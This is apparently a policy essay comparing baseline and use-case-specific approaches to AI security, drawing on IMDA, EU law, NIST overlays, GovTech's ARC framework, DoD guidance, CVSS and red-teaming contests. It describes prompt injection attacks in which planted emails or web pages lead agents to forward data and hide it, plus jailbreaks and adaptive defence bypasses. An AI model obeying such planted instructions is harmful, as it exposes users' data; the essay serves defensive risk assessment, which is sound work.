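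The risks rank differently in the kit's account of CREX, a startup whose platform estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices and electricity bills. Inaccuracy again comes first, but CREX also treated adversarial manipulation as a key risk, because someone might prompt the platform to report zero emissions, and it worried about leaks of clients' corporate data. Attackers have an obvious motive and could easily try to exploit the platform through the documents it processes. Both products rely on language models, but the order of their risks follows from what each product does, which is good support for the use-case-specific view.

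A security assessment, however, needs a method like OWASP's in addition to IMDA's. IMDA suggests judging severity by the stakes, the people affected, whether the product is external-facing and what it connects to. Its likelihood factors include human oversight, the volume of outputs, fine-tuning and task complexity, but none concerns an attacker's motive or skill. They are better suited to accidental failures, which happen more often as the number of uses grows, than to deliberate attacks.

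IMDA also considers it prudent to run simple tests on a small, representative set of prompts even for immaterial risks, giving data leakage from internal products as an example. The medical chatbot's developers would therefore still test for leaks, but less thoroughly than for wrong advice. Such tests take little effort and might catch a mistake in the ranking.

Developers can also reuse tests more easily for some risks than for others. IMDA found no suitable general benchmark for data leakage, because what counts as sensitive depends on what the product can access. It lists several public collections of common attack techniques for testing adversarial prompts, but cautions that developers may have to adapt them. Attack techniques seem to vary less between products than the harm they cause.

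IMDA wants organisations to set the pass mark next, before testing, so that they don't move it after seeing the results, although they may revise it later with proper justification. They can compare a product with human performance, similar products, an earlier version or the underlying model. Where failure would be severe or irreversible, IMDA recommends a fixed limit, such as zero failures on a benchmark for illegal content or self-harm.

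Litmus, a testing service that Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) built for public bodies, lets agencies adjust the required share of safe responses to suit each use. It offers 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe or embarrassing answers, and by default requires 95% of responses to be safe. This default is based on the judgement that most users of a government chatbot mean no harm, few will try anything sophisticated, and no product can resist every attack. Some failures, such as harmful specialist advice, need investigation even if they happen only once.

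A 95% pass mark on the full set of prompts allows up to 80 unsafe responses. That may be tolerable if the worst result is an embarrassing screenshot, but a determined attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 20 attempts would give about a 64% chance that at least one worked. Few organisations would accept that for an assistant that can forward medical claims. The same score can be a reasonable pass for one product and a clear failure for another, which is why IMDA refuses to set a universal figure. Under this approach, however, an organisation that misjudges its attackers will also choose the wrong pass mark.

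### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts the use-case-specific view into law. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness, and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes the Act's four tiers of use: prohibited uses, tightly regulated high-risk uses, limited-risk uses with transparency duties, and largely unregulated minimal-risk uses. The same language model could be part of products in different tiers.

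A system can be high-risk under the Act if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III. According to the National Law Review, these purposes include uses in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, so an insurer's tool for ranking job applicants would probably qualify. A system can also be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under the EU safety laws in Annex I and needs an independent assessment. An AI component that keeps a medical device safe would probably qualify this way.

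Amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) tie the second category more closely to use. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A use listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets certain conditions, but the provider must document that assessment before release.

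*Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout the system's life. They must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose, and evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. They must also adopt measures that leave an acceptable residual risk and test the system against thresholds suited to its purpose.

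The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness (reliable performance despite errors and faults) and cybersecurity. The systems must resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, and the technical solutions must suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks". Where appropriate, these solutions must include measures against poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not name prompt injection, but an injected instruction that alters a system's output seems to fall under the general duty.

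Under these articles, the obligation depends on the use, and the strength of the protection depends on the circumstances of that use. But they classify systems mainly by potential harm, with little regard to how likely an attack is. A hiring tool is high-risk even if nobody can attack it, while an email assistant that is widely exposed to attackers may not be. The Act also has obligations that don't depend on use. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that Article 55 contains separate provisions for general-purpose models, and finds legal shortcomings in both those provisions and Article 15.

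### A general law for digital products

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), takes the other approach. It sets cybersecurity requirements for hardware and software products, whether or not they contain AI. Some of these products, such as smart locks and baby monitors, must undergo a stricter assessment procedure.

Its reason for covering minor products is a serious objection to the use-case-specific view. An attacker can use a less critical device to get into a network and then move to more valuable systems. If the insurer assessed its policy summariser only by the harm a bad summary could do, it might overlook an unpatched server with access to the claims database. A good assessment would include that connection, but the supplier of a component often can't know what its customers will connect it to. The objection is strongest for ordinary security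 threats, which spread through shared networks and accounts.

The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act both apply when a product with digital elements is also a high-risk AI system. Prighter's *High-risk AI systems* reproduces Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act. Under that article, such a product counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it and the manufacturer's processes satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act's general requirements and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates this. The 2026 amendments added the same rule to the AI Act as Article 42(3). The AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements still apply separately. Taylor Wessing (2025) adds that the AI Act's assessment procedure covers such products, to avoid checking them twice.

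Even with a common minimum, the manufacturer still has to assess the risks specific to its product. The European Commission's *Recital 77* explains that this assessment should consider attempts by outsiders to alter the AI system's use, and Mishcon de Reya quotes the same recital's reference to AI-specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning. A manufacturer that encrypted everything but never considered poisoning would have a weak claim to have complied with either law.

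### Systems outside both laws

The Cyber Resilience Act covers only products supplied on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. It generally excludes software that runs remotely as a service. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the European Commission's final guidance distinguishes such software from software that users obtain and run on their own systems. The Act does cover remote processing when the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) recommends assessing whether a remote component is necessary in this way, and notes that an app from an app store falls under the law.

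The table applies these rules to an insurer operating in the EU. Its classifications are likely readings of the law, and small changes in the facts could alter them.

| Product | AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring software sold for customers to install | Yes, as an employment use | Yes |
| Hiring tool the insurer builds for itself | Yes, as an employment use | No, because nobody supplies it on the market |
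| Chatbot on the insurer's website | Probably not | Probably not |
| The same chatbot as a function of the insurer's mobile app | Probably not | Probably, as part of the app |
| Email assistant the insurer builds for its own staff | Probably not | No, because nobody supplies it on the market |

So the email assistant, by far the riskiest product in the invented figures, may fall outside both laws. Other laws can still apply. DLA Piper points to the NIS2 directive for digital services and to DORA, a regulation on information technology in financial services. But these laws place duties on organisations and their wider systems, so the insurer would still have to work out for itself that a stranger could use an email to instruct the assistant to forward a claim.

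The main duties under both laws have also not yet taken effect. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules from their general starting date of 2 August 2026, citing delays to technical standards and national authorities. Article 71 of the Cyber Resilience Act sets that law's dates. Prighter's *Entry into force and application* (2025) reproduces the article, and Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the same dates for reporting and most other obligations.

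| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: rules for the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: manufacturers' reporting duties |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: remaining duties |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk duties for products and safety components under Annex I |

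The 2026 amendments moved machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime, and the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

If a high-risk system is already on the market when the AI Act's duties for its type take effect, those duties apply only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. A hiring tool released in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Articles 9 and 15 for years if its design stayed the same, even if attackers found a new way to manipulate it.

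## A common minimum with additions for each use

A supporter of the layered view would give all ten of the insurer's products the same modest protection, then spend most of the remaining effort on the few that could do serious harm. With a common minimum, attackers have no neglected product through which to reach a valuable one, and staff and auditors know what protection they can count on in every product. The remaining effort is concentrated because skilled assessors are scarce, and if they spend a week on the policy summariser, nobody examines the email assistant that week.

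GovTech Singapore's *Introducing the ARC Framework* argues that an organisation can assess each system in depth, but cannot keep doing so for every deployment, configuration change and new capability.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, suggests in guidance for its examiners that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow (OCC, 2026). Technical sophistication is a poor guide to those consequences. A simple rules-based agent with authority to start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The regulator also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, so any stricter controls add to the ones a bank already has.

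The layered approach saves money by leaving most products without a full analysis. In the earlier invented figures, designing a common set of controls and applying it to all ten products cost £30,000, and analysing one product cost £5,000. Doing both for every product would cost £80,000. Suppose instead that a short questionnaire, at £500 a product, picks out three products for full analysis. The total is then £50,000, before any extra controls. Screening pays for itself when

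*s* < (1 − *q*)*A*

where *s* is the cost of screening one product, *q* is the share of products that go on to full analysis, and *A* is the cost of that analysis. Here £500 is well below £3,500. But the questionnaire has to pick the right three. If it misses the email assistant, that product keeps the minimum controls and all the risk they leave behind.

### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST is taking the layered approach by writing AI overlays that go on top of its existing baselines. On 20 October 2026, it renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned use cases: generative assistants, predictive AI, single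 agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers.

The overlay for predictive AI, which covers models that forecast or classify, is the furthest advanced. NIST (2026) prepared an outline of it for a January workshop. To build the overlay, NIST starts with the attacks in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy and finds controls against them in SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls. It then marks the controls that an organisation should already have because they belong to the moderate-impact baseline. Finally, it tailors the controls to the use case by changing a requirement, recommending a setting or adding guidance.

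The moderate baseline already includes least privilege, the rule that each user or program gets only the access it needs. The overlay adds advice on applying it to AI, such as giving the training pipeline, the running model and the monitoring software separate identities, each limited to particular datasets and computing resources. The overlay also adds a control against exfiltration (moving data out of a system without permission), which is not in the moderate baseline. How often to test for such leaks may depend on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is, so each organisation still has to assess its own case.

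NIST worked through 11 sample controls in this way and listed 48 more as candidates. Five of the 11 are already in the moderate baseline and six are additions. One of the additions is threat modelling by developers, so a moderate-impact system can meet the baseline without it. NIST adds AI-specific guidance to all 11 controls but doesn't rewrite any of their requirements. It recommends a setting only for vulnerability scanning, which organisations should do at deployment, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals based on risk. This sample suggests that much of the work of securing predictive AI is applying existing controls to new kinds of components.

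The plan assumes that every system is moderate-impact and that the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline. But a model that predicts faults in office air conditioning might be low-impact, while one that does the same job in a power station might be high-impact. The overlay could be hard to use for the low-impact system, because NIST may include an enhancement to a control without the control itself, assuming that the underlying IT system already has it. An organisation that chose the low baseline would have to check which controls were missing. NIST said in the outline that it intended to revisit the assumption, and asked for other ways to identify the controls an organisation can be expected to have.

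How NIST will resolve this is still unclear. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in the 2026 financial year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, it moved the target to the quarter ending in June 2026 and planned to finalize the whole series in 2027 if resources allow. As of its 20 October 2026 update, the project page listed no public draft, and the January outline was still the latest document.

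The list of attacks is changing too. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a new draft taxonomy that focuses on attacks against agents, with comments open until 18 December. The outline maps its controls to the 2025 edition, so NIST will probably have to redo some of the mapping, especially for the agent overlays.

### Maintenance from sensors and screening of applicants

The outline describes two use cases for predictive AI.

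| | Predictive maintenance | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predict equipment failures and automate work orders | Predict which applicants will succeed and automate the first screening |
| Input | Sensor and monitoring data that the organisation owns | CVs from the public |
| Later updates | Based on the maintenance that equipment actually needed | Based on the results of interviews and hires |
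| Where the model runs | On the organisation's premises or with a cloud supplier | On the organisation's premises or with a cloud supplier |

Anyone can supply input to the recruitment model by applying for a job, and every applicant has a motive to influence it, for instance by adding words that the model associates with successful candidates. An attacker can mislead the maintenance model only by tampering with a sensor or with its data in transit. Far fewer people can do that, and fewer still have a reason to, but if one succeeds, the organisation may miss a fault that stops production or injures someone.

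Both models learn from results, so false results could poison them. Applicants control their CVs but have much less control over the recruitment model's updates, because the organisation's staff record who did well at interview. The maintenance model's updates depend on repair records, so an employee or contractor would be the most likely person to poison it.

Some of NIST's candidate controls clearly suit one case better than the other. An organisation can restrict a maintenance model's input to trusted sources and approved formats, but a recruiter can only require a format, because they have to accept CVs from people they don't know. Controls on consent and personal information matter a great deal for applicants' data and very little for vibration readings.

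None of the 11 worked controls yet gives separate advice for the two cases, although NIST's proposed layout has room for notes on proprietary and public data. NIST also expects organisations to refine the controls for their own implementation and lets them adopt only the suggestions that apply to their use. The overlay currently explains how predictive AI differs from ordinary software, but employers must work out for themselves how using it for hiring differs from using it for maintenance.

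### Singapore's framework for agents

GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* (ARC) separates baseline risks, which it defines as applying to all agentic systems, from risks that come with a particular capability.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) traces the baseline risks to an agent's components and design. The components are a language model, tools, instructions and memory. The design covers how agents work together, what permissions they have and how people monitor them. Capabilities are actions the system can take by itself, such as searching the web, making payments, running code or changing files.

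Khoo and colleagues prefer capabilities to a list of tools because many search tools allow the same action, one tool can allow many actions, and the tools change quickly. They also expect people without technical training to understand risks more easily when the risks are described as actions. Capabilities are a good basis for the short questionnaire that a layered approach needs, because they are more specific than "this product uses a language model" but much quicker to establish than a full account of the use case.

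An organisation keeps the risks in a register. Each entry has a source (a component, part of the design or a capability), a way of failing and a resulting harm. The agent may fail by itself, an attacker may manipulate it, or a tool may malfunction. For example, "Prompt injection through a malicious website" has web search as its source and manipulation as its way of failing. GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* contains 46 risks and 88 controls. In the version that Khoo and colleagues printed, 18 of the 46 risks come from components and design, and 28 from capabilities. Even among the 18, three do not apply to every system, because they concern errors or messages that pass between agents and cannot arise in a system with only one.

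A developer lists the agent's capabilities, looks up the risks that apply, and rates each from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. A risk is relevant and needs controls if it reaches the minimum the organisation has set for each rating. The developer excludes the rest. Khoo and colleagues apply this method to two hypothetical agents.

| | Research agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Search the web and write a report | Build simple web apps for non-technical users and deploy them for testing |
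| Capabilities | Planning, conversation, web search | The same, plus choosing tools, running code, managing files and data, and managing systems |
| Minimum impact | 3 | 3 |
| Minimum likelihood | 4 | 3 |
| Applicable risks | 38 | 48 |
| Relevant risks | 10 | 25 |

For the research agent, prompt injection through a website stays on the list. It scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, because attackers have already done it elsewhere and need no access to the system. The agent's ten relevant risks have 17 associated controls. For the coding agent, the risk of deleting files or database tables also stays on the list. It scores only 3 for impact, since the apps never leave a test environment, and 4 for likelihood, since a similar product has done it. The coding agent has more relevant risks partly because it can do more and partly because its owner chose a lower minimum score.

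These totals do not match the register printed alongside them. The appendix of risk ratings for the research agent has 28 entries, not 38, and marks nine as relevant, not ten. Two of the ten risks originally counted as relevant have risk numbers that are not in the register, and the coding agent's 48 risks exceed the register's total of 46. The totals probably come from an earlier, longer register. By the printed register, 28 risks apply to the research agent and 37 to the coding agent. An agent with more capabilities still has more risks, but the totals are not reliable enough to estimate the work involved.

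The choice of minimums may also matter less than the examples suggest. If the research agent's owner lowered the minimum likelihood from 4 to 3, to match the coding agent's, the appendix would still yield the same nine relevant risks.

Separate minimums for impact and likelihood can produce odd results. With the research agent's settings, a risk that scores 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood needs controls, but a catastrophic risk that scores 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood does not, even though its ratings multiply to a higher total (15 versus 12). An organisation could avoid this by requiring controls for every risk with the top impact rating, whatever its likelihood.

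Rating capabilities one at a time can miss dangers that arise from combinations of them, such as OWASP's "lethal trifecta". Khoo and colleagues list such combinations among the risks likely to remain after controls are applied. They also acknowledge that nobody has evaluated the framework empirically, so its advantages over separate assessment are still unproven.

### When a mandatory control loses its risk

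Khoo and colleagues promise a set of minimum standards for every agent, based on components and design, whatever the agent's function or risk profile. They also sort controls into three levels. An organisation must adopt level 0 controls as they stand, should adopt or adapt level 1 controls, and should consider level 2 controls for high-risk systems. In the worked examples, however, the organisation uses minimum ratings to filter every risk, including those common to all agents, and needs controls only for the risks that remain.

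For the research agent, three of the common risks wrongly drop out because they score 1 for likelihood, even though each has a level 0 control attached.

| Risk that drops out | Reason for the low likelihood | Level 0 control |
|---|---|---|
| An untrusted or compromised language model | The agent uses verified models from trusted providers | Use only models from verified and trusted developers |
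| Untrusted text in the system's instructions | Delimiters separate users' text from the instructions | Put delimiters around untrusted text |
| Tools that an attacker has tampered with | The agent uses trustworthy search tools | Use only tool servers from verified and trusted developers |

In all three cases the likelihood is low because the control, or something very like it, is already in place. The low rating then removes the risk from the list, along with the reason for requiring the control. If a team later replaces the agent's model with a cheaper one from an unknown developer, the likelihood rating will be wrong. Unless someone repeats the assessment, the remaining list will contain no rule against the change.

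Other mandatory controls remain because the register also links them to a second risk. For example, logging the model's inputs and outputs is a control for both poor alignment, which drops out, and insufficient capability, which stays. Whether a minimum standard is kept therefore depends on how the register's compilers happened to link risks and controls.

GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* supports the reading that the control lapses. It tells teams to keep only the relevant risks and then review the baseline and capability controls for each, and it adds that not every control is feasible or effective in every case. The plain meaning of "must" in the definition of level 0 and the promise of minimum standards for all support the opposite reading, that the control still applies. The two readings conflict for an agent like this one, so an organisation that adopts the framework has to choose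 between them.

It would be better to keep the controls. The simplest way is to apply the level 0 controls for components and design before rating any risks, and to filter only what is left. The alternative is to rate each risk as though no controls were in place. This would probably put the compromised model back on the list, but assessors would have to imagine a system that nobody intends to build. Either way, an organisation would have to leave out controls that cannot apply. For example, one level 0 control is a binding agreement that the model's supplier will not log or train on the organisation's data, but an organisation running a model on its own servers may have no such supplier.

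The ambiguity could affect organisations well beyond GovTech. Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI* reports that IMDA's national framework refers readers to ARC for sample controls.

### Recording departures from the baseline

The US Department of Defense also lets organisations depart from common controls, provided they record the departure. Its 2025 guide covers AI systems that the department or its contractors operate. Each organisation decides which of the suggested controls are appropriate and feasible, but may not use tailoring to skip steps or accept unmanageable risks.

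As in NIST's tailoring process, the system owner records each departure in the security plan. The authorising official, who decides whether the system may operate, considers the departure along with test results, the system's mission and the actions the AI performs. If the departure leaves a risk unmitigated, the owner must enter that risk in a plan of action and milestones, a list of open problems that the organisation must track and close.

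The same process applies when tests find a serious flaw. Administrators fix any high or critical finding in the infrastructure, and data scientists retest the model in case the repair has affected its behaviour. If nobody can fix the flaw before deployment, the official can refuse authorisation, or proceed and justify the decision in the plan of action. Department policy requires monitoring, but an official may accept the risk of leaving a system unmonitored in certain use cases. The official must then document the reasons in both the plan of action and a formal exception to policy.

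This would prevent the problem in GovTech's research agent. The owner could still decide that a control on the source of models was unnecessary, but the decision would appear in the security plan with a reason and an official's approval, where someone proposing a cheaper model a year later could find it.

The department also separates what many AI systems can share from what it must check for each model. The infrastructure that runs a model needs an authorisation to operate. The model needs only a cybersecurity assessment, whose results go into the infrastructure's file. It may also inherit some controls from the infrastructure. Adding a model to an approved system typically requires no new authorisation unless the official decides otherwise or the system's risk changes. Organisations can also reuse one another's evidence if they check that it meets the new use's requirements.

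The procedure leaves the decision to officials. DoD states that there is currently no single answer to what evidence is sufficient, and each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk, so two officials could reach different decisions about the same system. A third person can at least use the record to compare their reasons. A small company has no authorising official, but it can still require a written reason and a manager's signature whenever a product lacks a common control.

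### One flaw, two scores

Software security has a numerical version of the layered approach. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. The base score rates the vulnerability itself under reasonable worst-case assumptions and is the same for everyone. The environmental score adjusts the base score for one organisation, based on how it has set up the affected system and how much it depends on that system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The software's supplier or a public database usually provides the base score, but the organisation using the software has to work out the environmental score.

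Suppose that a flaw in some server software lets anyone on the internet read confidential files, without logging in and without help from a user. Under version 3.1 of CVSS, the base score for a flaw confined to one component is the sum of two parts:

exploitability = 8.22 × access × complexity × privileges × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × loss

CVSS assigns a fixed value to each possible answer for each term. For this flaw, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. A high loss of confidentiality alone counts as 0.56, so impact is about 3.60. The sum of the two scores, rounded up to one decimal place, is 7.5, which CVSS rates as high.

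Suppose two of the insurer's products run on this software. An attacker can reach the policy summariser's server only from the same local network, and the documents on it are not very confidential. The email assistant's server faces the internet and holds medical claims.

| | Base score | Policy summariser | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internet (0.85) | Local network (0.62) | Internet (0.85) |
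| Weight given to confidentiality | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Exploitability | 3.89 | 2.84 | 3.89 |
| Impact | 3.60 | 1.80 | 5.39 |
| Score | 7.5 (high) | 4.7 (medium) | 9.3 (critical) |

The insurer should repair the email assistant's server first, a priority it could not have worked out from the base score alone. If the insurer skips the local assessment, each environmental value defaults to the base value and both products stay at 7.5. This is a sensible way for a layered system to handle missing information, because an unassessed product keeps the common rating. In GovTech's example, by contrast, a control already in place could remove a risk from the list altogether. Version 4.0, published in 2023, calculates the scores differently but keeps the distinction between base and environmental severity.

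CVSS fits a model's weaknesses less well. It was built for flaws that a supplier can usually describe and repair, and version 3.1 offers only two values for the complexity of an attack, low and high. Neither value clearly applies to a model that follows a planted instruction one time in five. Severity is also only part of risk, and neither score estimates how many people will try the attack. DoD similarly treats known vulnerabilities as only one component of an official's decision.

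### Where to draw the line

A critic could reply that layers do not resolve the original dispute. The insurer nearly adopts the baseline view if it puts tests for prompt injection in the common layer, and nearly adopts the use-case-specific view if it puts only logins and software updates there. Existing documents differ on which measures should be common. ETSI requires every developer and operator to analyse threats, while NIST's overlay would add threat modelling by developers to the moderate baseline as one of six additional controls. ETSI also expects every AI system to withstand adversarial attacks, whereas GovTech's register attaches its level 0 filter for prompt injection to agents that search the web.

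The critic is right that the layered view does not say where the line should go. It does allow an organisation to decide separately for each control, which is easier than choosing one philosophy for everything. Let *c* be the yearly cost of a control for one product, *a* the cost of finding out whether a product needs it, and *p* the share of products that do. Let *m* be the share of those products that assessors overlook, and *L* the yearly loss that the control would have prevented in each. Deciding case by case costs an average of *a* + *p*(1 − *m*)*c* + *pmL* per product, while giving the control to every product costs *c*. The control therefore belongs in the common layer when

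*a* + *pm*(*L* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)*c*

Suppose two-step login costs £200 a product, nine products in ten need it, and checking whether a product needs it costs £100. Requiring it for every product wastes an average of £20 a product, which is less than the cost of checking. The insurer should therefore require it everywhere, even if its assessors never make a mistake.

The filter for prompt injection is a harder case. Suppose it costs £5,000 a year, would prevent a loss of £45,000 in each product that needs it, and takes £2,000 of an assessor's time to consider. If only one product in ten needs the filter, it belongs in the common layer only when assessors overlook more than 62.5% of the products that need it. If half of the products need it, that threshold drops to 2.5%. People who disagree about where to put the filter may therefore agree on the method but differ over how many deployments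 the attack can seriously harm and how often assessors fail to recognise them.

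## Does every AI system share the same weakness to attack?

Supporters of the baseline view predict that skilled people who attack enough AI models will succeed against all of them. Supporters of the use-case-specific view predict that the success rate will vary greatly between settings. Both can be right, because attackers could succeed against every model but do so more often in some settings than in others. A model that withstood a long, well-funded attack would count against the first prediction, and similar success rates across products would count against the second.

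Most of the evidence concerns language models, especially agents. It comes from contests and laboratory tests, not real incidents, so it shows whether attacks can work but is little help in estimating how often criminals try them.

### Public contests against agents

Red teaming is attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public red-teaming contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. They succeeded more than 62,000 times across 22 leading models. When the organisers reran a selected set of the attacks, most models failed nearly every test within ten tries, and the attacks also worked well on two models outside the contest.

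Some newer models resist those attacks much better. Anthropic has stopped reporting its Claude models' results on the benchmark that came out of the contest, because the models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses a newer benchmark instead. Attacks from 2025 therefore cannot show whether 2026 models share the weakness, and later contests are better evidence.

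*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest that the security firm Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and British and American government institutes. Participants planted instructions in something an agent would read, such as an email, a code file or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it.

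The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models from nine developers. Of these attempts, 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded, and at least one succeeded against every model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%.

This strongly supports the baseline prediction. The organisers hid the models' names, and most models faced a similar number of attackers, so the result is unlikely to come from attackers singling out one company. The attacks also carried over between models. Gray Swan reran 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, and their success rate on each of the other models was between 44% and 81%. Dziemian and colleagues suspect a shared cause, such as the way developers train models to follow instructions.

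Participants broke every model, but they did not break every model in every scenario. Of the 37 scenarios counted in the results, they found a working attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 but on Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13. The contest included about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5.

The percentages are also hard to apply to a real product. Participants could read the conversation before their planted text and knew which action to cause, advantages that a stranger emailing an insurer would rarely have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound for single-step attacks. Real rates may still be higher, because the total includes failed experiments by beginners, and an attacker who didn't need to hide the result would have an easier task.

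### Attackers who study the defence

Developers can add defences to a model, such as a filter that looks for planted instructions. Researchers often test these defences against a fixed list of known attacks, but an adaptive attacker learns how a defence responds and keeps changing the attack until it works.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two studies that attacked published defences. Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight of the defences they tested against indirect prompt injection, with success rates above 50%. Nasr and colleagues reported rates above 90% against twelve defences, some of which were meant to stop jailbreaks (attempts by a user to override a model's safety rules). Their paper, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), also describes a contest in which people attacked five defences. An attack in the contest counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and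 the attacker's, a harder test than the paper's automated attacks had to pass.

These studies give good reason to distrust a low score on a fixed test. They are weaker evidence about ordinary deployments, because an adaptive attacker needs some way to learn from failure. *Beyond Pattern Matching* attributes both results to attackers who had access to the model's internal calculations or could work out what the defence would block. A criminal who emails the insurer's assistant and gets no reply has neither advantage.

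*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests the two situations separately. In one, the attacker can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and see how it responds. In the other, the attacker prepares web pages against a different agent and uses them on the target without practicing on it first. An assessor reading a success rate needs to know which attacker produced it.

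The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. These jailbreaks override a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. Computer Weekly reports that the time the team needed to find them rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

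Having to spend several hours would deter a casual attacker but not a determined one. AISI's result also applies only indirectly to the insurer's email assistant, because the attacker in a jailbreak is the user, not an outsider who sends an email.

### Can anyone fix prompt injection?

Contests can only cover the models that people have attacked, but NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* gives a reason to expect the same weakness in the rest. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop this completely by writing queries so that the database never treats the user's text as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection, because a model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. NCSC thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever totally mitigate prompt injection the way programmers can mitigate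 SQL injection.

According to the same post, quoted by The Record, prompt injection will remain a residual risk that no product can fully mitigate and that organisations must manage through careful design and operation. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, has also acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

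The Decoder's article focuses on a seemingly contrary result. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in 129 browsing scenarios with its strongest safeguards on, and no attack succeeded.

That result is impressive, but it doesn't prove that attacks are impossible. If no attack succeeds in *n* independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. If each scenario counts as one trial, up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable. A new kind of attack might not resemble the tested ones at all. Anthropic still describes preventing prompt injection as one of its highest priorities.

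NCSC's argument applies to the model, not the whole product. Limiting permissions still works, because an assistant that has no permission to forward mail can't forward a claim, whatever the model does.

### One model, different rates

A system card describes a model and the tests its developer ran before release. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gave separate prompt injection results for coding, browsing and computer use, in which the model operates a screen with a mouse and keyboard. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one succeeded.

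| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original automated attacker | 200 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 200 | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

In coding and computer use, the added safeguard checks incoming material for planted instructions before the model acts on it. In browsing, Anthropic also used a second check that blocks dangerous actions. The safeguards made a large difference in coding and browsing but none in computer use, where only two attacks had succeeded without them.

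Much of the range in the rate without safeguards, from 0.07% to 56.87%, comes from a second model, so these figures support the use-case-specific view less than they seem to. When Anthropic's software flags a request as possible hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5.1. In the first coding test, the older model handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and no attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. In the test with the stronger attacker, every successful attack came through the older model.

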